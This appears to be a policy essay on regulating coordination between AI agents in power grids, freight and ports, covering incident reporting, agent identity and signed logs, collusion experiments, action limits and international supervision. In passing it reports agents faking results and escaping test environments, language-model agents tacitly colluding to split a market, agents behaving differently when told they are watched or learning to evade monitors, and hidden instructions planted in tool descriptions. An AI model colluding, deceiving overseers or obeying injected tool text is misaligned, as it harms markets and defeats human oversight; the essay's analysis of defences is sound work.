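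Low reporting supports the case for a legal duty, but a broad duty can produce more reports than the recipient can handle. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says industry objected to the rule's scope, cost and overlap with other duties, and that the agency was considering changes. A narrower rule would give analysts less to read but could exclude small companies whose reports are needed to reveal a pattern.

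Companies' most convincing complaint is duplication. In 2023 a US government council counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and CIRCIA will not replace them. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that a listed defence contractor would still have to report to the Department of War within 72 hours and file a disclosure with the financial regulator within four days of determining that an incident is material. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements. A company may be able to avoid reporting to CISA if it has already reported the incident to another federal agency that shares information with CISA.

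The EU has the same problem. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected devices and software have had to report severe security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act, which Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026) describes as a further layer of complexity. To limit repetition, the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 if they already have an equivalent duty under another EU law. This saves paperwork, but it could send a report about a power shortage to a cybersecurity team looking for intruders and leave the AI regulator uninformed.

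CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, describes incidents in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA hopes these common terms will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated, and supporters of general reporting want the same for AI incidents. But the catalogue covers only what attackers do, and no attacker is involved when two AI-controlled batteries hold back power. A form for AI incidents would need its own vocabulary, with at least a field for the other systems involved.

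### METR's proposal for AI investigations

METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, has proposed a method closer to aviation's. AI companies would log every case in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents in May 2026, including faked results and escapes from test environments.

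Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether several copies of a model colluded. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, which would require running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

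This proposal is unusually relevant to coordination because it includes a question about collusion, which none of the reporting laws in the table requires a company to answer. The Hugging Face case also supports METR's argument for outside help, because at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. A developer with a similar delay would struggle to report within two days.

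METR's plan, however, is designed for AI developers and would need changes to work for infrastructure. A developer holds the transcripts from all copies of its model and can hand them over. But the programs of battery companies A and B may come from different suppliers, run on different servers and contain trade secrets that each company must keep from the other. METR also needs a company's permission to investigate. An accident investigator can compel an airline to hand over a flight recorder, and an investigator of AI operators would need the same power over both battery companies and their suppliers.

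## The case for identity, logging and interoperability rules

The power to demand evidence from battery companies A and B is useful to an investigator only if the evidence exists. If the companies' AI agents share a password with other software, keep no copy of their messages and use a private channel, nobody can establish afterwards which agent agreed to what, or on whose behalf. Supporters of identity and logging rules want infrastructure companies to record this information routinely. They argue that to supervise coordination, authorities must be able to identify each agent, read what it sent and received, and inspect the channels it used. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* describes model registries, unique identifiers for AI systems and central incident reporting as a possible foundation for public oversight.

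Many supporters also want *interoperability rules*, which require different companies' systems to exchange specified data in a common format and respond to it in a specified way. Airliners' collision-avoidance units and drone companies' flight-plan services already work like this. Companies can still choose their own software, and an authority knows where to look for the messages.

### Identifiers, registries and signed logs

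An agent identifier would work somewhat like a vehicle's number plate. A company would apply for a credential for its bidding agent, and an issuer would check that the company exists and use a cryptographic key to link the identifier to the company. The agent would sign every bid and message with the key, and any recipient could check the signature. A registry would list the responsible company, the software supplier, the current version and the actions the company has authorised.

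The company must also be able to withdraw or reduce an agent's authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives the example of a company that lets a purchasing agent spend 20,000 dollars. Partway through a negotiation of several days, the company cuts the limit to 10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An agent that makes binding commitments for a power plant or port would need to recheck its authority before each one.

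A signed log could work as follows:

1. The agent's software records the time, the agent's identifier, the software version, the data the agent read and the bid or message it sent.
2. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the new entry and the hash of the previous one. Anyone who later alters an old entry changes every hash after it.
3. The company signs the log and regularly sends the latest hash to the regulator, while keeping the contents to itself.
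4. After an incident, the company hands over the log. The regulator recalculates the hashes to check for alterations, then compares the messages in A's log with those in B's.

Reid and colleagues point out that a signature commits a company to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened. If one company leaves out a message that the other recorded, the regulator will notice the difference, but if both leave it out, their logs will agree even though both are incomplete. Supporters therefore also want agents to use channels that others can inspect. For example, a gateway run by the market operator could keep its own copy of every message.

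Identifiers are also of little use if one company can collect hundreds of them and pose as a crowd. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. Electricity markets have an advantage because the owner of a large battery must normally register before bidding, whereas an agent that looks for freight on the open internet may never have registered with anyone.

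### Common protocols for tools and agents

One of the two leading agent protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools. An MCP server lists its tools, describes each in ordinary language and specifies the inputs it accepts. The agent picks a tool, sends a structured request and receives the result. A trucking company's agent could use MCP to ask a port's server when a container will be ready.

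Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists its abilities, its address and how callers must prove their identity. Another agent can then send it a task, and the two exchange messages until the task is done. Neither agent has to reveal its model or its reasoning. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP to a new fund at the foundation that December.

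These protocols standardise how agents communicate, but they omit much of what a regulator needs. Neither requires a company to keep a log for an outside authority. A2A messages can also contain free text, so two batteries' agents could use standard messages to agree to hold back 60 MW each. Reid and colleagues warn that even companies using the same format can understand a field called "deadline" or "authorised" differently. A terminal might read a ship's deadline as the time it must arrive, while the shipping line reads it as the time it must leave.

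Reid and colleagues also warn that Microsoft, Amazon and Google may adopt different standards for agents or implement the same standard differently. No institution has clearly taken on the job of making the companies' identity systems compatible.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main American effort. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with partners including the National Science Foundation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST also planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

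Work on identity has advanced furthest. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that in February NIST asked how companies should identify agents, whether an identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke credentials. NIST wants to build on existing standards where it can. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* names several, including OAuth, which lets people give one application limited access to another.

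NIST staff published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), drawing on more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should take part in higher-stakes decisions. The agent's actions should go into a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully satisfy every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide.

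None of this is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors and government purchasing. The identity project mostly concerns how an organisation controls the agents that use its systems. It could help a regulator prove that one organisation's agent submitted a certain bid, but not that another's agent was responding to it.

### Who can act against collusion

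Reid and colleagues sort uses of AI agents into three tiers, according to the least amount of common governance that applies to every agent involved:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. A warehouse with a single owner would fit here.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or receive from whoever runs the shared platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents, while the platform can provide identities, logs and monitoring.
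- **Open environments.** Agents meet strangers on public networks, and nobody has the authority to issue identities to all of them or shut them all down. A company can restrict its own agent or join voluntary standards.

Their examples of federated governance include Tesla's Autobidder at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia and freight booking. HappyRobot's agents already negotiate freight rates by phone and email for companies including DHL, although the trucking companies they negotiate with still mostly use people.

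Agent identity is hardest to establish in open environments. Reid and colleagues compare the lack of a certificate issuer for agents to the gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites with free, automated security certificates. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to create such an issuer, but none has taken on the task.

Their controls for algorithmic collusion focus on federated governance and are split between the company and the shared framework. A company can replace free text between agents with fixed forms, review the agents' messages and written reasoning, and watch for signals in the timing or size of bids. It can also run a "honeypot" test, in which it tells an agent in one trial that it is being watched and in another that it is not, and keeps everything else the same. If the agent behaves differently, the company has reason to distrust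 the agent's good conduct under supervision.

Collusion usually makes money for the company whose agent takes part, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the common rules would have to make these controls compulsory and require companies to share monitoring data. The platform operator could then look for synchronised price changes or similar shifts in supply, and trigger a circuit breaker that pauses the agents involved.

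That last measure needs care in electricity. If a circuit breaker disconnected two large batteries during a shortage, it could cause the blackout the regulator wanted to prevent. A safer version would switch them to a preset bid and keep them available.

The framework offers options and does not recommend new laws. It covers agents built on large language models, but not necessarily narrower learning systems, which include much of today's bidding software.

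The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a broader agenda in September 2026. It grew out of a Paris workshop with 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* names five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent identifiers and model registries.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
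- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

### Public penalties in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published rules with automatic penalties could reduce collusion between agents. Two language-model agents each ran a firm that could make two products. Each round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and their combined output determined the prices. The agents could see the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and keep notes, but could not message each other. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

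The market came from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. The price of each product was 100 dollars minus half the number of units the two firms made of it. One firm could make the first product for 40 dollars a unit and the second for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, sell them for 70 dollars each and earn 1,800 dollars. The firms can arrive at this division without talking if each discovers that leaving the other product alone is more profitable.

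The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Ungoverned:** the agents' instructions were to maximise profit.
- **Constitutional:** the instructions also prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. They mentioned possible monitoring but set no penalty.
- **Institutional:** a program checked the market results every round and applied penalties from a published set of rules.

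In the institutional condition, the program checked for simultaneous changes in output, output that stayed unusually similar between the firms, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised. A firm first received a warning. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of 200 dollars. As a last resort, the program could suspend it from the market for a period such as five rounds. If the market pattern improved for two rounds, a firm could earn credits towards a lower fine. Each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover, and the program recorded every penalty in a permanent log.

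The researchers set out when such penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round. In the calculation above, dividing the market earns each firm about 356 dollars more. If the program detects this collusion half the time, the penalty must cost at least 711 dollars.

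To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome. They combined these into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They ran each condition 90 times.

| Result | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
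| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban hardly helped, and the average score of GPT-5 Mini pairs rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. The institutional condition had the lowest score for all six pairs of models, but it also needed constant enforcement. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

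The improvement is large, but the design makes it look more general than it is. The program penalised specialisation and market dominance, and the collusion score measures the same two things. The notices even included advice to diversify. The lower score therefore partly reflects agents learning to avoid fines. Reported profits were also lower, but those figures reflect the fines, and the main results do not include the prices customers paid. It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the penalties, because only the institutional agents received personal feedback every round.

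Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their simple two-firm market omits contracts, hidden information and new competitors. They did not test larger groups or agents that could talk to each other, and they warn that agents may learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The researchers could calculate the competitive outcome exactly, but a real regulator could not.

The experiment supports identity and logging rules only indirectly. The program used public market results and did not require access to agents' messages or reasoning, but it needed a way to identify which firm to fine.

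### Coordination without messages

The most obvious weakness of a system based on recording messages is that it misses tacit collusion, which involves no messages. Batteries A and B could have valid credentials, keep perfect logs and use an open protocol, and still both hold back 60 MW.

Supporters can answer that logs should cover decisions as well as messages, as the Australian Energy Regulator already suggests for automated rebids. To let an investigator replay the evening, A and B would have to keep the exact software and data they used. If an agent used a language model, the investigator would have to run the replay many times, because the agent can give different answers to the same input. The model's supplier would also have to keep old versions available.

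Agents' written reasoning might reveal more. In an example by Reid and colleagues, several retailers' agents independently work out that undercutting rivals only lowers everyone's profits, and monitoring their reasoning exposes the pattern. But many bidding programs write no reasoning, and the reasons an agent does write down may not be the ones that drove its decision. A company that trains its agent to avoid setting off the monitor may also teach it to collude less visibly.

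### A common protocol and a common fault

When a protocol lets every agent use the same tool, a faulty or hacked tool can reach every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a popular server. Its tools keep returning the data agents expect but add hidden instructions, and within hours agents at dozens of unrelated organisations are following them. Reid and colleagues also cite research showing that altered tool descriptions on real MCP servers were highly effective against language-model agents. If a forecasting tool for batteries, warehouses and ports had such a fault, a common protocol could help spread it across all three.

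The same protocol could make it easier to replace the faulty tool. Suppose twenty batteries depend on one forecasting service, each through a custom-built connection that would take months to replace. With a common format, their owners might switch suppliers in a day, or continuously compare forecasts from two suppliers. This would reduce the dependence on one supplier that leads to correlated behaviour, provided the alternatives were independent. Two services that used the same model could make the same mistake.

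Easy switching can also make a market unstable. Reid and colleagues imagine household agents that shop for the cheapest energy retailer. A small price cut attracts thousands of them at once, the retailer raises its price in response, and they all move to the next one. A compulsory delay before each switch would stabilise this market, but it would be a bad rule for a battery that has to respond within seconds when the grid's frequency drops.

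Supporters' best answer to the risk of shared faults is that a rule can specify a common message format and still let companies build different software to handle it. Registries would also help after a fault, because an authority could look up which companies used the affected version. Signatures would let an agent check where a tool came from, but they would not reveal an honest supplier's mistakes.

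### Who may see the records

Transparency can also help competitors coordinate. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission warned that detailed market data lets bidding software predict rivals' behavior. A public registry could make this worse by revealing which firms use the same software and version, which could help their programs predict each other's reactions more accurately. In the Institutional AI experiment, the notices sent to each firm showed whether its rival was under investigation, which real competitors might find useful.

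Supporters can reply that each party should see only the records it needs. A port needs to know that a trucking agent is genuine and which company is responsible for it. The regulator may need the software version and the full log, while competitors need neither. Restricting access this way would limit what rivals learn, but the regulator would hold many companies' commercial secrets and become an attractive target for hackers.

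Cryptography could reduce how much data companies share. Reid and colleagues describe credentials that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its bank balance. A battery operator could similarly prove that its battery holds enough charge for an emergency contract without disclosing the exact amount. Rivals would still see the market price, and bidding programs could still learn from it.

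## The case for limiting what AI systems may do and connect to

Records help investigators only after someone suspects coordination, and tacit collusion gives little cause for suspicion. Supporters of strict limits would therefore rely less on detecting unsanctioned coordination and more on narrowing an AI operator's *action space*, the set of actions it is technically able or permitted to take. Their aim is that two systems either cannot coordinate or can do little damage if they do.

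In the example of the two batteries, from which the market needs 90 MW, a rule could require each company to offer at least 45 MW whenever its battery had enough charge. When both did, they would cover the 90 MW, the gas plant would stay off and the price would remain at 100 dollars. The programs could still learn to hold back power above the minimum, but they would gain nothing by it. Nobody would have to establish whether the programs had responded to each other or merely shared a forecast.

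The rule has drawbacks. If the market needed 150 MW, the minimum would have to rise to 75 MW. A company that wanted to save its charge for a worse shortage at nine o'clock would have to sell some of it at seven.

### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It mainly concerns agents built on large language models. The agencies sort the risks into five classes:

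- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one example, a purchasing agent can use a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments in the agent's name.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from poor choices at the start, such as checking an agent's permissions once and never again.
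- **Behaviour risks** include agents that meet a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data, which can carry one component's error to all the others.
- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which of them caused the mistake.

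The agencies' main advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Taken literally, this advice would stop an infrastructure company from letting an AI agent place a large battery's bids in the electricity market, though it would hardly affect older bidding programs that do not use a language model.

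The agencies pay more attention to interconnected agents than most regulators do. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who controls B can also influence A. A single compromised agent could spread false information or use hidden channels, leading to "large-scale coordinated misbehaviour that is difficult to attribute and contain". The agencies are mostly concerned with attackers, but they also accept that ordinary interactions between agents can become unstable.

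One proposal is to separate agents with different jobs, isolate the riskier ones and give each only the access its task requires. Several agents would have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents means little if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, and agents that collude would presumably approve one another's requests.

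None of this is binding, and the agencies do not penalise companies that ignore it. They describe their guide as general material and accept no liability for it. The guide also treats security as each organisation's own task, so it has no rules for how rival companies' agents interact in a market.

### RAND's simulated grid

The most direct evidence for limiting the actions AI systems may take comes from a simulation. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) adapts a 2020 model of an electricity grid to examine what happens as more of the companies running the grid adopt AI.

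The model has two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much to take. Each player *i* chooses an amount of power *P*ᵢ and receives a payoff *u*ᵢ:

Generator: *u*ᵢ = −(αᵢ*P*ᵢ² + βᵢ*P*ᵢ) − λ|*M*|

Load aggregator: *u*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ) − λ|*M*|

The first part of a generator's payoff is its production cost, which αᵢ and βᵢ determine. *U*ᵢ is the aggregator's benefit from supplying its customers. *M* is the mismatch between the power the generators produce and the power the grid needs, including losses in the wires. The penalty λ is large enough that the mismatch matters to every player.

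The researchers judged the grid by its total welfare, the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the mismatch penalty. This total includes the penalty only once, although every player bears it in full. So if one player changes its output while the others keep theirs fixed, its own payoff and the total change by the same amount.

Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. The program disconnects some players at random, to imitate faults in the communication network.
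2. It picks one player at random. A disconnected player repeats its last action.
3. A connected player compares the payoffs of its available actions, assuming that everyone else stays put, and chooses one.
4. All other players keep their previous actions, and the next step begins.

The choice in step 3 is partly random. The probability that player *i* takes action *a* is:

Pr(*a*) = exp[*T* *u*ᵢ(*a*)] / Σ exp[*T* *u*ᵢ(*b*)]

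The sum covers every action *b* the player can consider. A high *T* makes the best action very likely, while a low *T* makes the choice more random. Suppose *T* *u*ᵢ is 5 higher for a good action than for a bad one. The good action is then about 148 times as likely. If those are the only two options at every step, the player will still pick the bad one about seven times in 1,000 steps.

Players with AI could choose any action in their range. Human players could choose only actions close to their current one, because the researchers assumed that people cannot evaluate every option and dislike large swings. They tested one, three, six, ten and twelve AI players of each type, and six AI players among only the generators or only the aggregators. They ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

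With one AI generator and one AI aggregator, total welfare rose slowly to an average of about −15,000, close to the best level in the model. With a few more AI players, it reached that level faster and stayed fairly stable. As the number of AI players grew further, welfare rose faster still, but more runs later dropped towards a much worse state at around −4.5 million.

Tapia and colleagues attribute this critical mass to the size of the mistakes each kind of player makes. A human player's bad choice changes its output only a little, and the next players can compensate. An AI player's bad choice can move output across its whole range. The next player may be unable to compensate, because a generator can only partly correct an aggregator's error and human players can take only small steps. As long as most players are human, they act as a buffer. With many AI players, another large mistake is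 likely to occur before the grid has recovered from the first.

The researchers then restricted the AI players to nearby actions but kept their other advantages. The runs settled at about −970,000, which avoided the collapse but gave up about a fifth of the difference between the best state and the worst. Tapia and colleagues think a somewhat wider limit might do better. They also tested AI that decided more often, lost its connection less often or picked the best action more reliably, and none of these advantages alone caused the collapse.

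This evidence is limited. The study covers one model of one grid, and it is a working paper without formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original results. They found the same stable state near −4.5 million as the 2020 study, but also the much better state near zero, which that study did not find. The apparent welfare loss from AI may therefore be partly a product of their version of the model. Their text also describes the same graph as showing three AI players of each type in one place and six in another, which leaves the critical mass somewhere between three and ten.

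The comparison also defines "AI" very narrowly, as an operator with more options than a person and the same tendency to choose badly now and then. A real AI operator might make fewer large errors than a person, or worse ones. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading blackouts.

The simulation's main limitation is that it models interaction but not collusion. The generators' payoff doesn't include a market price, so no player could earn more by holding back power the way batteries A and B did. The result supports limits on large, sudden moves, but it is not evidence that limits prevent companies' programs from colluding.

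Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI in less critical positions where a mistake cannot do disproportionate harm.

### Four measures compared

A regulator could put hard limits on an AI operator's commands, require human approval, separate networks or make companies use different suppliers. The measures work against different problems:

| Measure | Private deal between AI agents | Tacit collusion through bids | Faulty shared forecast |
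|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Reduce what the deal can achieve | Reduce the gain, if they apply to bids | Reduce each company's error |
| Human approval | May expose the deal if the approver reads the messages | Weak, because each bid can look reasonable | May catch an obviously wrong forecast |
| Network separation | Closes unapproved channels | No effect, because bids must reach the market | Little effect if the forecast comes through an approved channel |
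| Different suppliers | Little effect | Uncertain | Fewer companies make the same mistake |

### Hard limits

A *set point* is the value a controller is set to maintain, such as an output of 40 MW, and a *ramp rate* is the speed at which the output changes. Engineers can program limits on both into a simple controller between the AI operator and the equipment. If the AI operator orders a battery to go from full charging to full output in one second, the controller slows the change to the permitted rate, whatever the reason for the order.

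CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with eight American and foreign partners, recommends similar precautions for AI in industrial control. Its advice, which is also voluntary, is that infrastructure companies should set safe operating bounds and decide in advance when a plant must return to ordinary automation or manual control.

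The main drawback of a ramp limit is that it slows the response. A battery limited to 10 MW a minute needs ten minutes to reach 100 MW, but after a large plant fails the grid may need that power within seconds. The controller could lift the limit whenever the grid's frequency drops, though engineers would have to test that exception as carefully as the limit itself. Tight limits could also reduce the benefits that RAND's European study found in software that adjusts customers' demand.

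Limits on physical output do not necessarily restrain a bidding program, which can raise the price by offering less power without any sudden change in output. A minimum offer, like the 45 MW in the earlier example, would prevent large reductions but could still let small ones through. In the scenario from the Australian Energy Market Commission's staff, generators withheld only a tenth of their cheaper volume. A limit would have to permit reductions of that size to leave room for honest changes of plan.

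### Human approval

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) analyses a bill that would have required state agencies using AI to run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve every action before it happened. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it would be the first such law in the country. The bill passed the Senate 37–0, but the last step listed in LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) is a hearing that the Assembly Appropriations Committee postponed on 29 August 2025.

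The bill would have let the agency review a system's actions periodically if approving them in advance was "substantially disruptive". This exception is sensible, since some systems are useful only because they are fast, but it would have removed the approval step from those systems. The bill also covered only state agencies, not private battery companies.

A trader who supervises 20 batteries, each of which sends a new bid every five minutes, would have to approve 5,760 bids a day, or one every 15 seconds around the clock. Nobody can study a forecast, a price and a battery's charge in that time. After a few hundred harmless bids, most people would start clicking "approve" without reading them.

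Speed is also a problem when a decision needs thought. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth says that an alert about a cyberattack can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. Grid control rooms have more practice at quick decisions, so his figure does not apply directly to them. But CISA warns that AI in direct control can let a problem escalate before staff notice it, that false alarms distract them, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

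Having a trader at each company approve its bids would do little to stop the two batteries from coordinating, because each trader would see only their own company's bid and a plausible reason for it. But it would leave a named person responsible for each bid, which could help a regulator prove intent.

A better rule would require human approval for only a few important decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest classifying actions by their likely impact and whether they can be undone. They want system designers or the company's staff, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. A trader might approve the program's limits each morning and then review only plans to withhold more than 30 MW during a shortage, though the program could still learn to withhold 29 MW without approval.

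### Network separation

Separation limits which computers can reach one another. CISA and its partners recommend that a plant send data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the plant. The AI can then analyse the plant's condition, but its advice has to return through a person or a tightly controlled channel.

CISA has since asked companies to prepare for much more drastic separation. Its CI Fortify programme, launched in May 2026, asks them to plan for cutting control systems off from suppliers, telecommunications and business networks during a crisis (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Companies should be able to run this way for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. MeriTalk's *CISA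 Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November CISA again called for divided networks and minimal access, this time because attackers were using AI agents against infrastructure.

These measures are meant for attacks, and permanent isolation would be a poor way to run a market. A battery cut off from market data cannot respond to a shortage, and port operators cut off from shipping lines do not know when to expect a ship. Even partial separation is difficult in old plants. *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026) lists outdated equipment, operating constraints and the safety of physical processes among the obstacles. CISA adds that divided networks make it harder to collect the data an AI system needs.

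Separation also does nothing about a fault that is already inside the network. Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine that isolation is not enough without internal controls, though his company has a commercial interest in that argument. The US National Security Agency proposes "zero trust", the continuous verification of every user, device and communication, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. This would expose an impostor, but not two genuine bidding programs that follow each other's prices through the market.

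### Different suppliers

If 20 batteries of 100 MW each use the same program, one faulty update could take 2,000 MW out of service. If four suppliers each ran five of the batteries on their own program, a faulty update from one supplier would remove only 500 MW, which the grid could replace more easily. Faults might become more frequent, because four programs contain more errors than one, but each would affect fewer batteries.

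Using AI from a variety of suppliers costs money because companies have to test more products, train staff on different systems and connect equipment that may use incompatible data. CISA lists the large number of suppliers among the reasons AI is hard to integrate in industrial plants. A small supplier may also have fewer people to find and fix security flaws. If a regulator capped each supplier's share of the market, some companies would have to buy a program they considered worse.

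Variety also helps only if the programs are independent, so a regulator would need to know which forecasts and language models each one depends on, not just who sold it. Variety would not necessarily prevent tacit collusion either, since two different programs can both learn that withholding power is profitable.

### Limits that add up

Even when each company's systems are strictly limited, their combined effect can be large. If each of 300 batteries may reduce its output by 10 MW in a minute, the fleet can remove 3,000 MW in that time without any owner breaking the rule. A lower limit for each battery would reduce the danger, but it would also slow the fleet's response when the grid needed help. To set a limit for the whole fleet, someone has to know what all 300 batteries might do at once and divide the allowance among competing companies.

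## The case for a central or international supervisor

A national regulator could divide that allowance among the batteries in its own country, but the grid they serve may extend across a continent. Suppose a supplier sends a faulty forecast to batteries in nine European countries, and each country loses 400 MW of battery output. Each national grid manager could cope with its own loss, but the grid the countries share would lose 3,600 MW, more than the sudden loss of 3,000 MW for which continental Europe sizes its fast reserves. Each regulator would see a modest fault in its own country, and perhaps none of them would have authority over the supplier.

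Supporters of a central supervisor argue that only a body above companies and states could see all nine faults at once and order the supplier to withdraw the forecast. Flights and supply chains also cross borders. AI agents in all three sectors may run on the same few language models, so a flaw in one model could reach a power company, an airline and a port on the same day.

Many governments could not investigate such a flaw alone. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, calls countries' capacity to assess AI risks "deeply uneven". HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he cited 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

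How much power the supervisor needs is a separate matter. It could hold any of four powers, and each would have helped differently with the faulty forecast:

1. Collecting information. Nine reports would have pointed to one cause.
2. Setting standards. A rule could have required every large battery to check its forecast against a second source.
3. Inspecting. Inspectors could have examined how the supplier tests its updates.
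4. Giving binding orders. The supervisor could have made the supplier withdraw the forecast that night.

Governments have let international bodies collect information and write standards for decades, but have been much slower to let them inspect companies or give orders.

### ICAO: standards, audits and the right to differ

ICAO, the UN aviation agency, mainly writes standards. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval. A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference. This option makes it easier for governments to accept standards they did not vote for, but it also leaves gaps in where the standards apply.

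A new standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption, and fitting new equipment takes longer, as the 13-year wait for the improved TCAS software showed.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited states to check whether each national authority supervises its airlines properly. It cannot ground an airline, so it relies on other governments to apply pressure. After an ICAO audit of Thailand, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO then publicly flagged a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

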